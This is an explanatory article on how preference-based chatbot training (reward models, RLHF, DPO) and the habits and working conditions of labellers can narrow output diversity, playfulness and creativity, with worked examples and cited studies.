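# How preference-based training rewards shape output diversity, playfulness and creativity in chatbots

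## How a chatbot learns from preferences, and how variety is measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program that predicts text, and further training turns it into a chatbot. In preference-based training, which is part of this process, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI presented as crucial to the first ChatGPT in late 2022.

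Chatbots also give less varied answers after such training than the raw models they come from, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, and several groups before them found. Researchers call a large fall in variety diversity collapse, or mode collapse. Preference judgements are one possible cause, but other steps in the training narrow a model's output too. Separating their effects requires understanding what each step does and how variety is measured.

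### One prompt through the pipeline

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Given a prompt such as "tell me a joke about coffee", the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different text each time.

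A base model's output is varied, but much of that variety is often useless. Asked for a joke, it may produce one, but it may equally produce a second request ("tell me a joke about tea"), the rest of an imaginary forum thread, or an advertisement for a café. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that its author still revises, gives a real example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

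Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on conversations in a fixed question-and-answer format, and normally only on the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly ten thousand examples, most of them written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. After SFT, the model reliably answers our prompt with a joke. This step doesn't use preference judgements, but the choice of examples already favours some kinds of joke over others.

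Now come the comparisons. The model writes two answers to the prompt, and a labeller, a person whose job is to compare model answers, sees both:

A. Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged.

B. Decaf is coffee's understudy: it knows all the lines and nobody wakes up.

If the labeller picks A, the record in its simplest form contains the prompt, the two jokes and the labeller's choice. It doesn't include the reason for the choice or the other jokes the model might have told. The preference data consists of tens of thousands of such records.

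### From comparisons to scores

A comparison covers only two answers, while training needs a verdict on any answer the model may produce. The usual bridge is a reward model. Engineers take a language model, often the fine-tuned one, and fit it with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. They then adjust it until its numbers agree with the labellers' choices as well as possible. "Agree" has an exact meaning here, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

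P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the police-report joke (A) scores 1.5 and the decaf joke (B) scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice, so the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

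As Lambert explains, the model assumes that each answer has a single underlying strength, which labellers' choices reflect with some noise. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer the pun, the other 27 only reduce the estimated gap between the two answers' strengths, even if they chose differently because they have a different sense of humour.

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning can begin. The chatbot answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. The scores cannot have the field to themselves, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a chatbot that pursues a stand-in hard enough ends up with text that scores well without being good. The standard objective therefore contains a brake:

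maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer drawn from the chatbot in training (π), and r is the reward model's score. The first term is the expected reward. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the chatbot has moved from the model it started as (π₀, normally the fine-tuned model). It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π₀, then averages this over the chatbot's own answers. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

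*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sets beta at 0.05, following earlier work on summarisation. If the starting model told the police-report joke once in a hundred tries and the trained model tells it every time, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The penalty is 0.05 times that, or 0.23 points of reward. The change improves the objective only if the joke outscores the alternatives by enough to outweigh this penalty. Because the objective has a closed-form solution, one can calculate this trade-off exactly without running an experiment.

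The reward term scores each answer separately, so a chatbot that tells everyone the same joke gets that joke's full score every time. Only the KL penalty counteracts this, and it protects variety only indirectly, because it penalizes departures from the starting model whether or not that model was varied. If fine-tuning has already reduced the chatbot's repertoire to three jokes, the penalty keeps it near those three.

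Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, which trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it replaces the reward model's score with beta times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the chatbot and its probability under the starting model. Each update therefore raises the winning joke's probability relative to the losing joke's, with both measured against the starting model. Unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't require the chatbot to generate new answers during training, but both methods teach the chatbot the preferences in the data.

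### Who does the judging

Much of the preference data used in RLHF now comes from AI judges, language models that compare or score answers in place of human labellers, mainly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a strong model costs less than a cent.

The developers of OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The list doesn't include wit or originality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference stage of OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, into 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 10,000 multi-turn conversations, and another 125,000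 pairs from a rule of thumb called delta learning. This rule counts a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's, without anyone reading either. The developers kept both large sources because each improved different skills, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

The mix of human and AI preference data used to train the leading commercial chatbots is not public. Lambert reports that their makers still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and his rule of thumb is that it has much more noise and much less bias than AI data. That difference could matter for questions of taste, because the quirks of many labellers partly cancel out, whereas a single AI judge that slightly favours puns would apply that preference to every pair of responses.

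A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check rather than anyone's preference, such as whether a sum is right, a program passes its tests, or an answer has the three paragraphs the user asked for. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines, training on verifiable rewards comes last, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and in Olmo 3 it runs without a KL penalty. This stage can also narrow a model's output, so comparing a whole chatbot before and after training cannot by itself show that the preference data caused the narrowing. There is no automatic check for our coffee joke. The nearest substitute is a rubric, a written checklist that an AI judge uses to grade each answer. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest museum exhibits. It requires exactly five artifacts, which a machine can count, and "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which is a matter of taste.

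Commercial pipelines are more complex than this outline. They run through many rounds, and several recent ones train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists. Researchers can track how variety changes from step to step in the open models, whose intermediate versions anyone can download.

### Putting a number on variety

To measure variety, researchers give a model the same prompt many times, often sixteen, and compare the answers. Kirk and colleagues drew sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues did much the same across fifteen tasks. But the two groups used different values for temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. The first group set it at 1 and the second at 0.6, and a lower temperature by itself makes answers more alike. Figures can therefore be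 compared within either study but not between the two.

Lexical diversity is variety in wording. The usual measure counts the different words and phrases of up to five words in the sixteen answers, then divides by the number expected by chance in text of that length. Dividing corrects for length, because longer answers contain more different phrases.

Semantic diversity is how much the answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of embeddings, so a score near 0 means that all sixteen answers say much the same thing.

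Lexical and semantic diversity can diverge. "The espresso went to the cops after somebody mugged it" shares almost no words with joke A, but it is the same joke. Karouzos and colleagues found this on a large scale when they had models write stories from short prompts. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the finished version that reasons before answering, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By a third measure, in which a classifier decides whether two texts contradict each other, the stories were still logically distinct. A claim that a model's output is "less diverse" therefore needs to specify the measure.

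Measured variety also depends on which answers one compares. Kirk and colleagues measured variety within a prompt by scoring the sixteen answers to each prompt and averaging over the prompts. They measured variety across prompts by taking one answer to each of the 500 prompts and scoring that collection as a whole. A chatbot that always answers our request with the police-report joke scores badly within that prompt. A chatbot that has a fresh joke for coffee, tea and income tax, but builds every one as "Why did the...? Because...", may score well within prompts and badly across them. Users of a single chatbot notice sameness across prompts more readily, since few people ask the same question sixteen times.

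Averages of pairwise similarity are hard to picture, and so many studies add the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology. Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species: a wood of a thousand oaks and one birch has two species on paper and barely more than one in effect. The Vendi score does this for answers. One fills a table with the similarity of every answer to every other, divides it by the number of answers, n, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ, which are non-negative and add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

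Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For sixteen samples, the score is 1 if all are identical and 16 if all are wholly unrelated. Eight copies of one joke and eight of an unrelated joke score 2. Fifteen copies of the first and one of the second score 1.26.

The Vendi score depends on the embedding model that supplies the similarities. If one model rates every pair among sixteen jokes as 0.5 similar, the score is 7.1, but if another rates every pair of the same jokes as 0.8 similar, the score is 2.7. For this reason, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model, and readers should do the same when comparing Vendi scores. Some measures avoid embeddings. One in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) sorts answers into groups with equivalent meaning and computes the entropy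 over the groups, so sixteen answers in a single group score zero.

### Varied, creative, playful

None of these measures captures whether a joke is good. Sixteen strings of random letters would score very high on lexical diversity. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using their score alongside a measure of quality. Creativity usually means producing something both novel and good of its kind. A model needs diversity to be creative over many answers, because the fiftieth telling of a joke is not novel, but diversity is not enough, since answers can be varied and bad, as those of base models often are.

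A chatbot's writing can be both good and repetitive. In a story-writing test by Karouzos and colleagues, the base model's sixteen stories per prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones, while those of the two finished chatbots were equivalent to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the chatbots' stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The test cannot rule out that an AI judge favours the prose of other chatbots. Still, such a high win rate alongside such a large loss of variety shows that quality and variety can move in opposite directions.

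Playfulness is a separate quality that covers humour, wordplay, whimsy and a willingness to depart from the expected form of an answer. A reader can recognise it in a single reply. A chatbot that tells everyone the police-report joke is playful without being diverse. If it instead wrote sixteen different sober paragraphs on the history of coffee, it would show diversity but no playfulness. Training could well raise one and lower the other, so evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

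A labeller comparing two answers can reward the more playful one but cannot reward variety across a larger collection of answers, because they never see that collection. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives this as one reason the problem persists, since the typical single output improves and looks polished while the loss of variety is visible only across many outputs.

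Losing variety does no harm on many questions. A chatbot asked for the capital of France sixteen times should answer Paris every time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right at the first attempt 56 per cent of the time and the finished reasoning model 93 per cent, so some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring semantic diversity again among correct answers only. On one set of programming exercises, less than 10 per cent of the fall in diversity remained when they excluded wrong answers. On a test of following exact formatting instructions, 83 per cent remained, so most of the variety lost there consisted of acceptable answers.

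A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. The same study tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and took the most common of each model's sixteen answers as its final one. This procedure had helped the base model considerably on the mathematics problems, but on TruthfulQA it made every model less accurate than a single answer would have been, because the most common answer was so often the misconception.

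## What labellers are told to reward, and how long they have

Unlike the labeller in the coffee example, professional labellers follow written instructions, often under time limits, and their employers compare their judgements with those of colleagues. All three conditions could tilt preference data towards plain, expected answers before training begins, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

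### One labelling task

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip-maker Nvidia's labelling procedure in unusual detail, and Nvidia has also published about 40,000 comparisons that people made under it. A labeller sees a conversation and two answers to its last message, each from a different model. The labeller may search the web to check facts but may not consult a chatbot. They then choose one of six verdicts, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explain the choice in a sentence or two. They can also reject both answers as invalid, but they cannot declare a tie. Three to five people independently judge each pair.

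More than 6,400 people took part, through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. Labellers judging programming answers needed software engineering experience, and those judging science answers needed a relevant degree. The requirements were lower for general questions, which make up 46 per cent of the data and presumably include most requests for a joke or a story.

The contractor may also affect the verdicts. Scale AI's labellers mostly gave firm verdicts, while the overall verdicts from Translated's labellers clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its labellers, explicitly or not, to give firm verdicts. But the two groups judged different prompts, so the comparison can't establish whether the contractor caused the difference.

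### The criteria

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 asked labellers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Nvidia's first dataset in the series came with fuller guidelines, which *HelpSteer* (2023) prints. Labellers gave each answer a mark from 0 to 4 on five scales:

- helpfulness, or how well the answer serves what the user wanted
- correctness, which includes covering everything the user asked for
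- coherence, which includes consistency of content and style
- complexity, from words a child would understand to the language of an expert
- verbosity, from succinct to long-winded.

None of the five scales measures originality or humour. A labeller can still give a funny joke a 4 for helpfulness if the user asked for a joke, because top marks go to an answer that fits the spirit of the request. The omission matters more when the user hasn't asked for a joke. If a user wants to know how long to boil an egg, a whimsical aside about the hen doesn't raise any of the five scores, and a strict labeller might take a mark off coherence for the change of tone.

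Labellers can rate humour separately. Open Assistant, an earlier dataset, has labels for both humour and creativity, and the HelpSteer team used them in training a chatbot that takes a requested level of each quality as part of its input. In testing, they normally set helpfulness, correctness and the other HelpSteer qualities to 4, and set creativity and humour to 0, along with toxicity. Anyone running the model could request more humour, so the 0 was a choice of default rather than a flaw in the labels.

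Later instructions steered labellers away from style more openly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the developers told labellers to concentrate on the substance of an answer, then had a language model sort the written justifications by the factors they mentioned. Stylistic factors such as friendliness appeared in 5.9 per cent of them. The developers took the low figure as a sign that their guidance had worked. If it did, labellers probably also gave less credit for playfulness, since much of playfulness is style. However, the figure covers only the reasons labellers wrote down, and they may have left out style because they knew they were supposed to focus on substance.

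Some evidence suggests that giving labellers a list of criteria changes their opinion of the whole answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), two groups scored the overall quality of the same answers. One group first checked each answer for a list of errors, while the other chose its own criteria. The first group's scores tracked nearly every listed error more closely, though part of that gap could arise because the same group had marked the errors. If the effect is real, adding originality to the list should increase its weight in the overall score, but the experiment didn't test this. The list instead included giving opinions and acting like a person as errors.

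### Minutes per judgement

Most of what the public knows about time limits comes from journalists who interviewed Google's contractors. In 2023 Insider reported that contractors had between 60 seconds and several minutes to compare a pair of chatbot answers. Some said they guessed on technical subjects because they had no time for research, according to *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, Search Engine Land's summary of the story. Bloomberg found the same year that people reviewing answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes. The internal guidelines told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check," according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which recounts the Bloomberg story.

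The most recent account is Varsha Bansal's September 2025 article for the Guardian, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced on his website in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a firm that supplies labellers for Gemini, Bard's successor. One had 30 minutes per task when she started. Six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words each. Another had heard at first that quality mattered more than quantity, but said a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". Wages began at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for specialists.

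At 240 words a minute, a normal pace for an adult, reading two 500-word answers once takes a little over four minutes. A 15-minute limit therefore leaves nearly eleven minutes for the prompt, the facts and the rating, which is tight for checking medical claims but ample for noticing that an answer is witty. The much shorter 2023 limits of three minutes and 60 seconds allowed time to read only 720 and 240 words, so a labeller couldn't finish both answers. Any of these limits leaves time to read two one-line coffee jokes, but the shorter ones are too short for two short stories. If haste does harm variety, the effect would probably appear first in long creative writing.

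These accounts all concern one company's contractors, and some of the figures come from a single worker. They don't show what time limits are usual in the industry, or what they are in 2026. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, the Gemini labellers' deadlines would affect training only through the decisions managers based on the scores.

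Labellers can also be in a hurry without a timer, because many earn a fixed sum per item. Hosking and colleagues paid labellers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for quality and £0.60 to check a pair for errors, and reported median earnings of over £13 an hour. At that rate, labellers would have spent less than 83 seconds scoring a pair and less than 2 minutes 46 seconds checking one. To check a pair, they had to read a prompt and two answers, look for several kinds of error, and verify facts using Wikipedia or Google.

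Studies that logged labellers' time found large differences between tasks and between people. The 21 participants in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) each judged 100 items from a helpfulness dataset and 100 from a harmlessness dataset, taking a median of 47 and 48 seconds per item, excluding idle pauses. Talking through their reasons afterwards took about five minutes on average. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people read pairs of 450-word stories and rate them on six qualities. The median was 5.2 minutes per pair, but individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest person would have had to read 500 words a minute even if the ratings took no time, so they were almost certainly skimming.

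### What happens to an unusual verdict

Employers need to catch labellers who click at random, and some checks do this without penalising unusual taste. Hosking and colleagues, for example, inserted answers that belonged to a different prompt, and labellers marked these down more than 97 per cent of the time.

Agreement checks, by contrast, compare labellers with one another. Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts on each pair that agreed most closely and discarded the rest as outliers. If those three still differed by more than two points, they discarded the whole pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number.

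Suppose five labellers compare our two coffee jokes, with negative numbers favouring the police-report pun and positive numbers favouring the decaf joke. They answer −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, which average zero. But the record uses only the three closest scores, −2, −2 and −1. These average −1.7, which rounds to −2, so the pair is recorded as a clear win for the pun and the two labellers who favoured the decaf joke are not counted. If there were only three labellers and they answered −2, +1 and +3, the pair would be dropped. A pair recorded as zero would also have gone unused, because Wang and colleagues left ties out of the reward model's training.

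This procedure favours whatever the majority likes. If three of the five labellers had preferred the decaf joke, the judgements of those who preferred the pun would have been discarded instead. The procedure works against originality only if original answers divide labellers more than ordinary ones do, which seems likely for humour but which the dataset's documentation doesn't test. The developers knew that they were discarding more than mistakes. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which also used a two-point threshold, acknowledges that labellers may differ because of individual preferences rather than misunderstandings. Wang and colleagues also give as a reason for collecting human preferences that no automatic check can judge things like a story's creativity, pace and plot, on which labellers are also liable to disagree.

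Filtering happens after labellers have answered. It is harder to establish whether agreement checks also discourage them from giving unusual answers. The Guardian article has the most direct testimony. At GlobalLogic, several labellers rated the same case and held a "consensus meeting" when their ratings differed. One worker said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the answer. Casilli, whom Bansal interviewed, thought that people with more cultural capital or more motivation could sway such groups. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it happened is one worker's account. The pressure also may not favour conventional answers, since a domineering labeller may have eccentric tastes.

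### How labellers read and decide

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what labellers look at before they choose. They blurred the text on the screen, so that participants had to move the mouse over words to read them, and logged every movement. Three hundred people judged ten pairs each. The resulting collection, PreferRead, has three judgements on each of 1,000 pairs from a public dataset of helpful answers.

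In 54 per cent of trials, participants reread some of the text, most often the answer they went on to choose. They also tended to leave the ends of answers unread, and they skipped more words in the answer they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16), which suggests that many had made up their minds partway through. Agreement among participants was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

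A labeller who stops reading halfway could miss what makes a joke or story good, because a joke's point comes in the last line and a story's best idea may come in the last paragraph. Skipping the end matters less when the answer is a list of marinades. This is a guess, since De Langis and colleagues didn't study humour. They did find that pairs of labellers who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed, and concluded that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But agreement is a weak test of that, because two people who both miss the ending can still agree.

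Tone also affects how labellers judge answers, including their factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues gave several chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with great authority, and asked labellers to mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Style of answer | Labellers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
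|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, and labellers noticed the fewest in them. The gap between the errors labellers found and the errors present widened steadily as the tone grew more confident, although the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the exact rates are uncertain. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Labellers may reward a confident tone, or better answers may simply sound more confident. A playful answer can be both confident and unconventional, such as a joke told with complete assurance, but one that wonders aloud or undercuts itself would probably score lower.

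A more basic worry is that labellers may have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In 683 cases the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave three routine "Hello" replies from the bot scores of 10, 50 and 100.

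The researchers then sorted by hand the 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical both times. They judged that 25 involved no real preference and that 14 involved a preference made up on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. These counts cover only judgements that had already proved inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably do hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

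Using more labellers doesn't average out such inconsistency if it leans in one direction. It did in a second dataset used by Ghafouri and colleagues, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent labellers gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower out of 100, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain it. The researchers say they don't yet know whether removing unstable verdicts produces a better reward model. Their evidence also concerns harm and general approval, not humour or style.

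Comparisons between two answers are also less consistent when the difference is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the strong verdicts to test their models, which is sensible but leaves out close calls, as a preference between two competent jokes may often be.

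The reasons labellers give for their choices are even less reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In four out of twenty trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91 per cent of these trials. One participant chose a passable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, a muddled one that called Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

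The swap casts doubt on written justifications as evidence of why a labeller chose an answer. That doubt extends to the finding that style appeared in only 5.9 per cent of Nvidia's justifications. But the swap came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, and some of the explanations did match the answer the person had really picked.

### Does haste favour the safe answer?

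These findings don't establish that hurried labellers fall back on shortcuts that favour conventional answers, and so teach the chatbot to be conventional. Ghafouri and colleagues say that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they cite earlier literature for this and don't test it.

If haste only made labellers guess at random, it would, if anything, preserve variety. In the earlier example, 73 per cent of labellers preferred the pun, which put its score 1 point above the decaf joke's. If half the labellers ran out of time and tossed a coin, the pun's share would drop to about 62 per cent and the gap in score to 0.47. A smaller gap pushes the chatbot less strongly away from its starting model. But the effect of noise on a reward model depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels in a training set, the damage was slight if they belonged to the clearest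 pairs and severe if they belonged to the closest. As the noise increased, the scores also tracked answer length more closely, though that is a different bias from favouring conventional answers.

Time pressure would make chatbots duller only if hurried labellers favoured familiar answers more than unhurried ones do. They might, because recognising a standard good answer takes less effort than working out whether a strange one succeeds. But they might instead pick the more vivid answer, when a labeller with more time would notice that the duller one was more accurate. Typicality bias, a general preference for familiar text, could affect labellers' choices whether or not they are rushed.

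Data on how long labellers take don't settle whether time pressure favours conventional answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among labellers as a stand-in for strength of preference, and found that its correlation with time spent on a pair was only −0.08 within individual labellers. In PreferRead, people who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than people who agreed. In the study of story pairs, leaving out a fast reader changed the overall result about as much as leaving out much slower ones. None of these comparisons measured how conventional the winning answers were. They also covered people who set their own pace and may slow down because a pair is difficult, so they don't show how a time limit affects choices.

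A proper test would have two randomly chosen groups judge the same pairs of responses, one with 60 seconds and the other with no time limit, then train a chatbot on each group's judgments and compare how varied the chatbots' responses are. No published experiment appears to have varied labellers' time limits and measured the effect on the trained model's variety, so the link between deadlines and bland chatbots is an inference.

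Deadlines can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo 3's stories grew much more alike in meaning even though its developers produced nearly all of its preference pairs without human labellers. An AI judge may still have learned human habits from its own training data.

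## Why preference data favours the familiar and the widely liked

Labellers could push a chatbot towards conventional answers even if they had unlimited time. They may prefer familiar text to unfamiliar text of the same quality, a tendency called typicality bias. Because their tastes differ, training also has to merge their choices into one score, which tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. This merging can make answers more conventional even if no individual labeller prefers familiar text.

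### A liking for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that typicality bias is a basic cause of diversity collapse. In their illustration, a labeller prefers the police-report joke to a less common one about cold brew taking a gap year, and the trained chatbot then tells the police-report joke five times out of five.

The argument for typicality bias starts from psychology. People come to like things through repeated exposure, an effect that Robert Zajonc described in 1968. They also tend to judge text that is easy to take in as truer and better, which psychologists explain by "processing fluency", and they scrutinise information less when it fits what they already believe. This research, which predates modern chatbots, makes typicality bias plausible but doesn't show whether labellers have it or how strong it is.

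Measuring the bias requires a number for familiarity. Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability that a base model gives to an answer, since such a model finds common phrasing probable and odd phrasing improbable. They then split a labeller's score for an answer into two parts:

score = true quality + α · log(probability of the answer under the base model)

The score also includes a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to that prompt are compared. The weight α (alpha) is the strength of the bias, with zero meaning that familiarity makes no difference. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

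To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used the ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer data. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal ratings for correctness, using correctness as a stand-in for true quality. They then checked whether a base model assigned a higher probability to the answer rated more helpful. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens, because otherwise any long answer would count as improbable. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 available pairs and controlled for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

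The effect is moderate. In pairs with equal correctness, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival won about 59 per cent of the time when predictability was measured with Llama's probabilities, and 60 per cent with GLM's. One standard deviation means that the average token is nearly twice as probable. This corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35, roughly a third of the gap between our two coffee jokes in the case where 73 per cent of labellers preferred the pun.

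The figure of 0.57 can't be put straight into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so using 0.57 in the formula would overstate the bias a hundredfold. The result supports a positive α, but the size of α in the formula depends on how long the answers are. Even a small α matters because training can amplify it.

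### Predictable, or just better written?

In the test, labellers tended to give higher marks to the more predictable of equally correct answers, but this doesn't show that predictability caused the higher marks. Labellers may have preferred answers that were clearer or better organised. A base model will usually assign such answers a higher probability too, because muddled text is rarer in its training data.

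HelpSteer's ratings for coherence and verbosity could have narrowed this down, but the published analysis controls only for correctness. However, HelpSteer's correctness rating includes completeness, so matching on it controls for more than factual errors.

Improbable text often has something wrong with it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's temperature was only weakly related to how novel readers found the text and more strongly related to how incoherent it was. It also cites evidence that quality falls in both the most and the least predictable texts. If so, a single α can't describe the whole range, and labellers should stop favouring more probable text at some point before the blandest possible answer.

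Length may also be part of the explanation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several preference datasets in which labellers tended to choose the longer answer. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because more context precedes them, so longer answers may also have a higher average probability. If so, some of the measured α would be length bias.

The test may understate the bias. If easily read text seems truer, as psychology research suggests, labellers may already have given familiar answers higher marks for correctness. In some pairs with equal marks, the unfamiliar answer would then be the more correct one, which would hide part of the effect. Researchers could separate typicality from quality by rewriting an answer in less usual words, with the same content and equal care, and asking labellers to compare the two versions. The HelpSteer test instead relies on differences that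 already existed between the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also looked beyond HelpSteer. They took 2,500 pairs from each of four other collections and counted how often each of five base models gave the winning answer the higher probability:

| Preference data | Who judged | Winner was the more probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
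| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 58.8–61.7% |

Chance would give 50 per cent. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the lowest figure is compatible with no effect. The others are above chance, but this check is weaker than the first because the two answers in a pair could differ in correctness or any other respect. A base model that assigned higher probability to good answers than to bad ones would produce the same pattern. Even in the Skywork data, the less probable answer was preferred in nearly four out of ten pairs.

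The GPT-4 row shows that the pattern isn't confined to human labellers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that AI judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that one judge of creative writing preferred a typically AI style to the less predictable style of human writers. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. AI judges may therefore acquire their preference for the familiar mostly when they initially learn to predict text, and replacing human labellers with AI judges is unlikely to remove that preference from the data.

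### Counting wins instead of averaging tastes

The second bias arises when labellers disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns from choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning information missing from the model's input. The most obvious example is the labeller's identity, since the model is given the prompt and the two answers but not who chose between them.

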